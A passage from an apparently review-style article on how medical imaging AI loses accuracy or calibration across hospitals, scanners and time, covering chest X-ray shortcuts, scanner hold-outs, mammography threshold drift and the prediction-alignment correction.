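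| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as it ranked the patients within either training hospital, where its AUC was 0.733 and 0.805. Its AUC appears to fall by 0.12 in Indiana because the 0.931 it scored on the two hospitals' pooled images comes from comparing patients across hospitals. In roughly three quarters of the pairs compared, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank all of those pairs correctly, even if it has learned nothing about lungs. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that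 ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and its AUC on the pooled images was 0.861.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the rate of pneumonia was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A model could therefore use where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, even within one hospital.

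Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in much more than their pneumonia rates. For example, most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, and its labels counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

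| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, there was no gap between the internal and Indiana scores. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the internal score rose, but the Indiana score did not improve. It is less clear whether the Indiana score really fell, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap widely.

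### Leaving out one scanner at a time

Pritha and colleagues blocked this shortcut in a liver MRI study that held out each of three scanners in turn (a 3-tesla Philips, a 3-tesla Siemens and a 1.5-tesla Siemens). Their C index counts only pairs of patients examined on the same scanner, so a model cannot raise its score by recognising the scanner.

The neural network's advantage over the shape-and-texture model was larger on scanners absent from training. When all three scanners contributed training cases, the network had a C index of 0.750 and the shape-and-texture model 0.723. That difference could easily be due to chance, so this test alone would have given a hospital no reason to prefer the network. On scanners absent from training, the figures were 0.646 and 0.561, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

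They then looked for the cause of the drop. A classifier given only the shape and texture measurements identified the scanner correctly for 95.7% of examinations, compared with half for always guessing the largest group. They tried two ways of removing this scanner information. ComBat, a common method, aligns the average and spread of each measurement across scanners, but the scanner was still almost perfectly identifiable afterwards. The other method penalises the network during training for carrying information about the scanner. It reduced the accuracy of scanner identification from 83.9% to 71.3%, but the C index on new scanners was 0.640, no better than before. Across 13 versions of the models, how easily a classifier could identify the scanner did not predict how well the model worked on a new one. Pritha and colleagues relate this to a theoretical result that hiding the scanner cannot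 guarantee good performance on new scanners if the mix of disease also differs between scanners, as it did here.

They also tested how much a few local labels help by adding up to 40 labelled examinations from the held-out scanner to the shape-and-texture model's training data. With 40, its AUC for substantial fibrosis on the Philips scanner rose from 0.566 to 0.773. The AUC had been 0.819 with about 125 of that scanner's examinations in training, so 40 labels recovered roughly four fifths of the loss. AUC for cirrhosis rose less, from 0.576 to 0.693 on the 3-tesla Siemens scanner and from 0.533 to 0.595 on the 1.5-tesla one. This is encouraging for a hospital about to replace a scanner, although the labelled cases also teach the model about the new patients, not just the new scanner.

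A second experiment in the same paper used microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals. With DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, the AUC for tumour was 0.998 when the researchers split the images at random, which put images from the same patient in both training and testing. The AUC was 0.849 when they kept each patient's images together, and 0.877 when they held out a whole hospital. Comparing 0.998 with 0.877 would suggest a loss of 0.12 at a new hospital, but the whole loss comes from the patient overlap in the random split. Two networks trained on pathology images lost much less at every step.

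### Old thresholds at new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH's chest X-ray archive and tested them on 720 images from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They set the thresholds on NIH data and did not change them for the other hospitals.

The ranking of patients transferred well, but the thresholds did not. For the findings that the datasets shared, the better network's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one of 121 images) for pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, and from 40.9% to 13.6% for an enlarged heart. Both findings still had AUCs above 0.82. Sensitivity rose in other cases, for example from 20.2% to 44.7% for lung scarring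 in Hanoi with the other network.

This design keeps the model and threshold fixed while everything else can vary. The Hanoi images all show the chest from back to front, while most of the Stanford images with a recorded view show it from front to back. The median age was 48 at the NIH and 62 among the Stanford patients with a recorded age. The NIH labels come from software that searched radiologists' reports, and the Hanoi labels from the consensus of five radiologists who looked at the images. Chapagai and colleagues think the cleaner labels may explain the higher AUC in Hanoi. If so, the networks were no more accurate on the Vietnamese X-rays, and the AUC measured at the NIH understated their accuracy.

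The study mainly looked for a way to detect likely mistakes without knowing the true answers. It tested saliency maps, the coloured overlays that some products use to mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Maps that highlighted areas outside the chest were mostly not a useful sign of a mistake. Adding this information to the model's own confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more mistakes at the NIH and with fewer in Hanoi, so a warning rule fitted at one hospital could flag the more reliable results at another. Confidence alone was more useful. Keeping only the half of that network's flags that were furthest above the threshold cut the share of false flags in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%.

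### The same images with different answers

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured how much the labels alone can change a model's score. Two consultant radiologists labelled chest X-rays of 650 patients from Cambridge University Hospitals in the UK without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the written reports without seeing the images. The team then scored more than 20 existing models against both sets of labels.

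The two sets of labels often disagreed. Of 165 images in which the radiologists saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, 123 had no positive label from the report. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the disagreement was in the opposite direction, and the radiologists had not labelled 93 of the 148 report-positive images as positive. The radiologist who wrote the report knew why the patient had come in, and could call a hazy area consolidation where someone with only the image might call it an opacity.

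For the same models, patients and scanner, the average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. In the review by Yu and colleagues, a difference of 0.06 would count as a modest loss at a new hospital, and half of the algorithms lost less than that. The choice of model can also depend on the labels, since the model that ranked first for consolidation by the image labels ranked 13th by the report labels.

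Fytas and colleagues think neither reference is simply better. The image labels show what a reader can see, and the report labels show how a radiologist interpreted it for a particular patient. Report labels also depend on which section of the report they come from. In a second set of 735 X-rays from the US archive MIMIC-CXR, the researchers separately labelled each report's "findings" and its "impression", where the radiologist sums up. Agreement between the two sections averaged only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A department can therefore change its reference standard by switching from one section to the other, even if its radiologists stay the same.

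### A commercial product in one hospital system

Researchers who test a commercial product can seldom examine its training data, so they compare its results with the figures the manufacturer submitted to the regulator. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, a conference abstract from Emory University by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, reports such a comparison for software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT. They analysed 48,208 scans from one year, of which 3,136 showed a haemorrhage. Sensitivity was 81.5%, against 93.6% in the FDA clearance, and specificity was 97.4%, against 92.3%.

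Much of this difference could come from the threshold, although the abstract describes it as worse performance. If scores follow the same bell curves as in the mammography example, both pairs of figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.98. The software may have ranked patients at Emory almost as well as in the clearance study, but with lower scores relative to the threshold. In that case, Emory could recover most of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, if the product allows it, but would get more false alarms.

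Case mix could also explain the lost sensitivity. The software detected 95.9% of haemorrhages larger than 10 mm and 75.2% of small ones, which implies that about 30% of Emory's haemorrhages were large. On a test set where 89% were large, its sensitivity would have been 93.6%. It also detected 86.8% of acute haemorrhages but only 66.8% of chronic ones. The 2025 review *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes an earlier test of a commercial detector on 3,605 scans, in which sensitivity was also lower than expected and previous brain surgery reduced accuracy. Chavoshi and colleagues excluded haemorrhages after surgery, so a hospital with many neurosurgical patients could see worse results than Emory's.

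Errors in the labels might also explain the gap. The team had too many reports (48,208) to read by hand, so they used the language model GPT-4o to extract the answers. In a check on 100 cases, its specificity was 97%. Suppose the detector finds 93.6% of haemorrhages, and GPT-4o wrongly reported a bleed for 0.9% of the patients without one. About 420 of the 3,136 scans labelled as haemorrhages would then show no bleeding. The detector would correctly leave nearly all of those unflagged, and its measured sensitivity would be 81.5%. There is no evidence that this happened, but when a condition is rare, a small error rate in the labels is enough to produce the entire gap.

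A narrower design removes some of these uncertainties. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial detector on consecutive emergency patients at one Danish hospital, all scanned on the same machine within three months. It also compared the detector with a first-year radiology resident on the same scans. Differences between scanners cannot affect the result, and the resident's score gives some idea of how hard the cases were. However, the study cannot show how the detector would perform on the hospital's next scanner.

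### When the images were taken

To relate any of these losses to time, a reader would need to know when the hospitals made the images. The studies vary in how well they report this.

| Study | What differs between the compared figures | Dates of the external images |
|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital, patients, equipment, labelling rules | "Not available" for Indiana |
| Pritha and colleagues | Scanner and its patients | None given |
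| Chapagai and colleagues | Hospital, country, patients, X-ray view, labels | 2002–2017 for the Stanford archive as a whole |
| Chavoshi and colleagues | Hospital, patients, labels, perhaps scanners | One year, not named |
| Fytas and colleagues | Labels only | 2019–2021 for the Cambridge images |

In studies that report dates, the place and the period often changed together. Zech and colleagues used NIH images from 1992 to 2015 and Mount Sinai images from 2009 to 2016. The AUC of the network trained at the NIH fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and some of that could be due to newer equipment rather than the change of hospital. The AUC of the network trained at Mount Sinai fell by 0.085 on the NIH images, which are probably older on average. Since AUC fell in both directions, newer images are not simply harder, but the age of the images may have contributed to both drops. With only one figure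 per hospital, we can't tell how much.

Dividing the performance gap between two sites by the number of years between their datasets does not give a rate of drift. The rate depends on how much each change lowers performance and how often changes happen. Testing on a held-out scanner gives a rough estimate of the loss from changing scanners, though the estimate also includes the effect of different patients. How often a hospital changes scanners depends on its purchasing decisions. If a new scanner lowers AUC by 0.10 and the hospital buys one every ten years, the average loss is 0.01 a year, but the AUC would stay level for years and then drop by 0.10 in a single day.

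Chavoshi and colleagues came closest to measuring performance over time, because they had a full year of scans from one hospital system, but they reported a single sensitivity for the whole year. Splitting the data by month would have given about 260 haemorrhages per month, enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points between months but not a fall of two.

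## Experiments that change the image or the scanner on purpose

Most of the external tests described so far changed the scanner, the patients and the labels at the same time, so it was hard to tell how much each contributed to a loss in performance. An experiment can change one of these and keep the others the same. Researchers take a set of cases, make a second version of each image as another scanner or setting would have produced it, and run the same model on both versions. Both runs use the same patients, diseases and reference standard, so any difference in the results comes from the images, not from one group happening to have easier cases.

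The result estimates how much performance would change if a hospital replaced its equipment and nothing else changed. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the second set of images resembles what the new equipment would produce.

### Four mammography scanners and one threshold

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 12,285 breast screening cases from the UK. They used 3,221 other UK cases from Hologic machines (scanner A) to set its threshold where sensitivity equals specificity. They ran the network on cases from three other manufacturers, with and without a correction called unsupervised prediction alignment. The results below are for Youden's index.

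| Scanner | Country | Cases | Index without correction | Index with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto) | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens) | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE Healthcare) | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The AUC was about 0.89 on every scanner, according to the team's replies in the published *Peer Review File*. The network therefore ranked images about equally well everywhere, but the old threshold was wrong for scanner B. If the scores follow the bell curves of the earlier mammography example, an index of 0.295 at this AUC means a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 30%, or the reverse. High sensitivity with low specificity is more likely. On the new scanner that Roschewitz and colleagues use as their illustration, the average calibration error was 0.29, against 0.13 on scanner A. Only about 2% of the images show cancer, so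 scores that were too low could hardly produce an error that large. A screening unit that kept its threshold would probably have had far too many false alarms.

The balance between sensitivity and specificity also moved substantially on scanners C and D, although the table makes them look unaffected. Youden's index adds the two measures together, so a gain in one largely offsets a loss in the other. On the same bell curves, a small shift in scores could take a model from 81% on both measures to 88% sensitivity and 71% specificity, and the index would fall only from 0.61 to 0.59.

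### How prediction alignment works

Prediction alignment uses no labels. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference set, here the scanner A cases, and record what share of the scores falls below each value.
2. Do the same for a recent batch of images from the new scanner.
3. Match the two lists by rank. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.40 and 90% of the new scores are below 0.65, a new score of 0.65 becomes 0.40. Straight lines fill in the values between the matched points, which is why the method is called piecewise linear.
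4. Convert every later score from that scanner in the same way and compare it with the old threshold.

The conversion maps a score s from the new scanner to F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)), where F_ref and F_new are the two cumulative distributions. In the earlier example, where a software update added 0.7 to every score, it would subtract 0.7.

Alignment keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A hospital could get the same flags by moving the threshold, but alignment corrects every score, which matters if clinicians read the score as a risk. Alignment reduced the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, almost its value on scanner A.

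About 250 unlabelled cases (1,000 images) from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance, and results were close to their best with 500 cases. Many screening units see 500 women within days. But at the cancer rate on scanner B, only about 18 of 1,000 images show cancer, so the images without cancer determine nearly all of the conversion.

### Time in the simulations

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated changes over time by arranging their cases into weeks, starting with 250 cases a week. In one scenario, scanner B gradually replaces scanner A. In another, scanner B joins scanner A until each handles 250 cases a week. In a third, they imitated a manufacturer's update to the image-processing software by sharpening scanner A's images from a certain week on. Each week, they fitted the alignment separately for each scanner, using the previous two weeks of images, and tested it on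 that week's cases.

Without alignment, sensitivity and specificity diverged in all three scenarios. With alignment, they stayed together except for a short disturbance after the software update. Some disturbance is unavoidable with this design because alignment relies on images from the previous two weeks. In the first week after the update, those images are all old, so they can't be used to correct for the change. They are not all new until the third week.

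The "new scanner" in the first two scenarios is the Hungarian dataset, so when the simulated clinic changes its scanner, its patients also change from British to Hungarian. One reviewer asked how the team knew that the differences came from scanners and not from populations. The team answered that scanner B was the make used at all four Hungarian sites, that cancer rates were similar in the two countries, and that other differences between the populations might exist. The drift in these scenarios is therefore the difference between the British and Hungarian sites, introduced over simulated time. The scenarios are good evidence that alignment can follow a gradual change, but weaker evidence about how far a British clinic's specificity would fall if it bought a Giotto machine, especially as the index fell sharply only on the scanner that came with a change of country.

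The software scenario doesn't have this problem, because the images before and after the update come from the same pool of scanner A cases. The direction of the effect is informative, but its size depends on how much the researchers chose to sharpen the images. A real update may also change contrast and noise.

### When alignment makes things worse

Alignment keeps the share of images above the threshold constant, which is right if the share of patients with disease is also constant. If prevalence has changed, the method removes the change as if a scanner fault had caused it.

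The harm depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the threshold on the bell curves is 1.28 and 0.8% of women have cancer. If prevalence doubled, alignment would raise the effective threshold to 1.31, and sensitivity would fall by about one percentage point. The distribution hardly moves because nearly all the scores still come from healthy women. The effect can be larger in pathology datasets. If the share of positive samples falls from 35% to 20%, alignment lowers a threshold of 1.00 to 0.62 to maintain the number of flags, and specificity falls from 84% to 73%.

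*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) found this in real images. It tested small neural networks that decide whether a cell in a breast cancer slide is dividing, each on a scanner absent from training. One correction kept the share of flagged cells the same as on the training scanners, which is equivalent to alignment when there is a single threshold. This raised one network's F1 score on the new scanner from 0.725 to 0.760. When the researchers resampled the cells so that 20% were dividing, the same correction did worse than no correction by about 0.04, and at 60% it did worse by about 0.01.

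Methods that make the opposite assumption, that any change in the scores comes from a change in prevalence, also failed. On one scanner, where 35% of the cells were dividing, the network flagged only 21%, and these methods estimated the true share at between 4% and 9%. Their F1 scores were between 0.52 and 0.55, far below the uncorrected result. Gao and colleagues did better by shifting the small network's scores until they agreed with those of a much larger model on the same unlabelled cells. This method reached an F1 score of 0.762 and held up when prevalence changed, but it depends on the larger model working well on the new scanner, and it helped little with one of the four large models they tried.

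Alignment also fails if the new scanner makes disease harder to see. One of the reviewers objected that mammography systems differ in their X-ray filters, detectors and processing, so the AUC itself may change, in which case rearranging the scores can't restore both sensitivity and specificity. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that their AUCs did hold across manufacturers. That is a fair answer for their network, but a hospital without labels can't check whether its own network's AUC has held. Suppose a worn detector lowers the average score of women with cancer from 2 to 1 on the bell curves and leaves healthy women's scores alone. Sensitivity drops from 76% to 39%, but the recall rate only drops from 10.6% to 10.3%, so alignment would correct almost nothing.

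Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest also monitoring patient characteristics, and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that a person can look for other causes.

### Degraded CT scans

A researcher with no second scanner can make existing images worse in a known way. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, did this with 21 chest CT scans from the public LIDC-IDRI collection and a publicly available network that detects lung nodules (small round spots, some of which are early cancers). The reference standard was 126 nodules, each marked by at least three of four radiologists. Soliman imitated a lower radiation dose by adding random noise with a standard deviation proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so a quarter of the dose doubles the noise, and imitated thicker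 slices by averaging neighbouring ones.

| Condition | Nodules found, of 126 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 57 | 45.2% |
| 50% of the dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| 25% of the dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The three small losses could be chance. Even if the network lost five nodules and gained none, an exact test on the paired results would give a p-value of 0.06. (The abstract also describes the 25% condition as a dose reduction of 25%, which would be a much milder change.) The loss at 5 mm is much larger, and sensitivity there was the lowest of the five conditions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. This loss has a physical explanation, and prediction alignment cannot repair it. A nodule 3 mm across fills at most three fifths of a 5 mm slice, and the rest is mostly air, so the nodule looks fainter.

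Soliman treats the 21 scans as external data, but LUNA16, the dataset on which the network trained, was also drawn from LIDC-IDRI, so the network may have seen some of them before. The baseline sensitivity of 45% is low for images from the same source as the training data. In one patient with ten nodules the network found none under any condition, and in another it gave confident detections in the wrong places. The images may have been prepared incorrectly, and a network that already performs poorly isn't a reliable guide to how much performance a working one would lose.

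A larger experiment points to a different setting. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial product on the scans of 300 consecutive participants in a screening trial in Tianjin, China. A CT scanner computes images from raw measurements using a filter called a kernel, which trades sharpness against noise, so one pass through the scanner can give several versions of the same chest image without extra radiation. For each version, the product had to decide whether the scan contained a solid or partly solid nodule large enough to determine the patient's follow-up. Two radiologists had agreed on the correct answer.

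With 1 mm slices, sensitivity was 77.5% with a medium-soft kernel and 31.5% with a hard one, and specificity was 87.3% and 91.0%, respectively. Going from 1 mm to 2 mm slices with the medium-soft kernel lowered sensitivity only to 74.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't contradict Soliman, whose large loss came at 5 mm.

The software detected 97 of the 111 important nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 91 with the hard one, but the type it assigned to them changed. Among the nodules that allowed a comparison, it agreed with the radiologists on type for 50 of 57 with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the hard kernel. In one patient it classed a solid nodule as calcified, and calcified nodules didn't count towards follow-up. A hospital that changed this one setting on its existing equipment could lose more than half of the software's sensitivity, and could get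 it back by sending the software images made with the medium-soft kernel. The radiologists had searched for nodules on medium-soft images, which may favour that kernel a little but is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 percentage points.

Soliman simulates dose reduction by adding noise to a finished image, so the noise lacks the texture that the kernel would give it, a limitation Soliman acknowledges. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* describes a more realistic method, in which researchers add noise to the raw measurements of 100 chest CTs to simulate 10% and 25% of the original dose, then compute the images with three kernels. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* uses real dose changes instead. Researchers put artificial nodules 3 to 12 mm across into a model chest and scanned it three times at each of six X-ray settings.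 However, the chest is made of urethane and styrene, and every nodule is a perfect sphere.

### One glass slide on several scanners

Patients can't have repeated mammograms for the sake of an experiment, because each one adds radiation. But a laboratory can scan the same slide of stained tissue on as many scanners as it likes.

In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients at a hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. They scanned every slide on a Hamamatsu scanner, a Leica scanner and a small, cheap Grundium scanner. Three models that the team had trained on slides from Sweden and Norway then graded the cancer on a scale from benign to grade 5.

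The design removes differences in case mix because the same patients appear on every scanner. All three scanners have the same share of cancers (175 of 339 slides), the same staining and the same pathologists' grades. In the liver MRI study, by contrast, holding out a scanner also held out its patients.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference in grades. The average kappa across pairs of scanners was 0.956 for a model built for prostate grading, and 0.905 and 0.929 for two models built on general-purpose pathology networks. Most slides got the same grade on all scanners, and most of the others moved by one grade. The same models' agreement with the main pathologist was lower, at 0.869, 0.788 and 0.848, so their grades differed less between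 scanners than they did from the pathologist's.

This is good news for a laboratory about to change its scanner, but a weighted kappa falls only slightly when grades shift a little. With this study's mix of grades, a scanner that moved one slide in five by a single grade would still give a kappa of about 0.97. High agreement also doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that makes the same mistakes on all three scanners will give the same grades on all three. The researchers compared the models with the pathologists only on the Hamamatsu images.

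Results also depend on whether researchers look at final grades or at the probabilities behind them. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines and tested 14 general-purpose networks on tasks such as predicting hormone receptor status. The AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so a threshold that was right for one scanner was wrong for another. The mammography networks behaved the same way, but here differences between patients can't explain the shift, because every machine scanned the same slides. Newer and larger networks were not reliably more robust. Two of the five scanners were separate machines of the same model, and their images were indistinguishable by eye, which suggests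 that replacing a worn-out scanner with an identical one is a much smaller change than switching manufacturers.

Smaller paired collections are now available to other researchers. *SCORPION* (2025), for instance, provides 480 regions from 48 slides, each imaged on five scanners. Such collections cover only scanning, the last step in making a pathology image. Laboratories also change their stains, chemicals and cutting thickness over the years, and rescanning the same slide holds all of that constant. In the prostate study, the older slides had faded, so the researchers cut fresh ones from the stored tissue blocks. That was sensible for comparing scanners, but it removed the effect of slide age from samples dating back to 2013.

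### Changes that nobody simulated

An experiment can measure only the changes that someone thought of making. Soliman varied dose and slice thickness, as many people would. Mao and colleagues found that changing the kernel cut the sensitivity of the product they tested by more than half. If they had varied only dose and slice thickness, they would have concluded that the product was stable. Someone planning such a test would probably not include an event like the database upgrade that changed the exported files of an eye-imaging platform.

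Experiments also don't show how often a change occurs. In the mammography simulation, the researchers chose the week the software update arrived, but a real clinic might not hear about an update beforehand. Real changes may also come together, for example when a department buys a new scanner, lowers its radiation dose and accepts more referrals at the same time. The losses measured in separate experiments may not add up to the loss from the combined changes.

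Researchers also remove problems that a working department would have to deal with. Muhammad Ali and colleagues rescanned slides by hand when a machine failed to focus. Mao and colleagues left out 35 scans because versions were missing, images were incomplete or quality was poor. Thiringer and colleagues switched off a filter that discards blurry parts of an image, because for some slides it discarded quite different amounts on different scanners. These decisions made the comparison between scanners fairer, but in a hospital, the blurred slides, missing versions and uneven filtering would all contribute to the new scanner's effect on the software's performance.

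## Studies that follow software through real time

In the simulations by Roschewitz and colleagues, the researchers chose the week of the scanner update. The breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, went through a real one. De Vries, Lip and colleagues put an AI product named Mia into live use there in 2023, as they report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). Before that, Aberdeen researchers had run an earlier version of Mia on three years of the service's archived mammograms. This did not affect any woman's care, but because the images were dated and the AI stayed the same throughout, the researchers could measure temporal drift directly. They found the tripled recall rate that Rotalinti and colleagues cite.

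### A scanner update in Aberdeen

The archive covered 55,916 routine screens between April 2016 and March 2019, and the service had found cancer in 450 of them. All the images came from five mammography machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The vendor had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never tested it on the Selenia Dimensions.

Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the threshold the vendor had set beforehand it would have recalled 47.7% of them, while the service itself recalled 5.0%. Its specificity in Aberdeen was 52.7%. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, an earlier test of Mia on 275,900 mammograms, found specificity between 89.2% and 96.1% in every group and consistent performance across manufacturers' equipment. Since Mia ranked the Aberdeen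 women well, most of the gap in specificity must come from the threshold.

The vendor then used a sample of Aberdeen images with known outcomes to choose a local threshold, 0.2938 instead of 0.1117 on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. The researchers plotted the recall rate at the new threshold by month and by machine. It jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. The AI had not been updated. The image files showed that the rate jumped because the mammography machines' own software was updated from version 1.7 to version 1.8 on those dates.

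| | Scanner software 1.7 | Scanner software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, range of monthly values | 8.3%–13.2% | 23.8%–38.6% |
| First human reader's recall rate, range of monthly values | 3.8%–6.9% | 2.5%–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The machines were updated on different dates, so the update was fairly certainly the cause. A change in the women attending, or in the season, would have affected all the machines at once, and the machines not yet updated served as concurrent controls. The human reader's figures also barely changed, so the new images were no harder for people to read.

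Pooling the results had hidden the jump in recall rate. Only about 18% of the screens came after the update, so if the recall rate was roughly 10% before and 30% after, the average over three years would be about 14%. The vendor then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for 1.7 and 0.4319 for 1.8. With these, the recall rate was 13.0% on images that had not been used to set the thresholds. The two averages are almost the same, but under the single threshold the software would have recalled nearly one in three women on the updated machines. The AUC of 0.95 also covers the whole period and does not show the jump.

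An ordinary local acceptance test would not have helped either. If Aberdeen had tested Mia on its own images in 2016 and raised the preset threshold, which was far too low, to 0.27, the recall rate would have been about 10%, and everything would have looked fine until the first machine received version 1.8. Recalibration closed the site gap but did not protect against the drift that followed.

With separate thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the service had found, while the first human reader flagged 261. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. However, its recall rate was more than twice the first reader's. These results are less certain for the new scanner software, because only 66 of the 450 cancers came from after the update, and the vendor needed 35 extra cancer cases from one machine to set the second threshold. The data show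 that the number of flags tripled, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the software still found as many cancers.

### What newer mammography work adds

The 2023 live study used version 3 of Mia on 10,889 women. Routine reading by two people found 106 cancers, and Mia detected 11 more. Because of the earlier finding, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the study. The vendor had advised recalibrating before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team kept thresholds derived from the archived images.

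The AI's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the archive. The difference is about four standard errors, so chance variation in which women attended is unlikely to explain it. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the cause was natural variability in recall rates or a change in the scanner software before the study began, since the machines were running version 1.10 by then. But the AI had also changed from version 2.0.1 to version 3, so the comparison mixes a product update with any drift. To separate them, researchers can run both versions on the same images, as in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Pausing scanner changes was a sensible precaution, but it means the study followed the software through seven months with fewer scanner changes than usual.

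The live study also ran into a problem that a study of archived images could not have revealed. Old IT code ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. These women had about the same cancer rate as the others, so the fault probably didn't distort the study's results. However, the software's benefit across everyone who attended was smaller than those results suggest.

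Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed a different product, made by Google, across a longer gap. They set its threshold on images from about 2016, then ran the software silently at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The AUC was 0.98 in both periods. They wanted a recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. The old threshold missed this target at both services, so they changed the threshold partway through.

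| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, threshold from about 2016 | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

This study includes a rare scanner comparison from the earlier period that can be checked against the later one. In the 2016 images, which came from five services, the AI recalled 6.3% of the women examined on Hologic's Lorad Selenia machines and 10.9% of those examined on the newer Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen. Seven years later, after newer machines had come into service, its recall rates at two services were 11.3% and 12.3%. Both were within about one and a half points of the 2016 rate on the newer machines. The pooled 2016 rate was 6.5% and did not indicate the later rise, because the newer machines had supplied only 4% of the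 images.

Part of this agreement may be luck, since Kelly and colleagues list other changes over the same years, including higher specificity among human readers and a different case mix. But the conditions for a good forecast were unusually favourable, because the scanner comparison took place within one national screening programme and involved a machine that hospitals were about to buy. Mia, from a different company, also gave too many high scores on the same model of machine, so the cause may lie in the images rather than in one product.

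The London study ran for about eight weeks at each service, which Kelly and colleagues consider too short to judge stability. Recall rates varied considerably from week to week, and the services found 73 cancers, far too few to detect a modest fall in sensitivity.

### Four systems followed for up to two years

Most of the mammography evidence concerns thresholds, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) measured whether AI systems in routine use kept ranking patients correctly. It followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their models, inputs and thresholds stayed the same.

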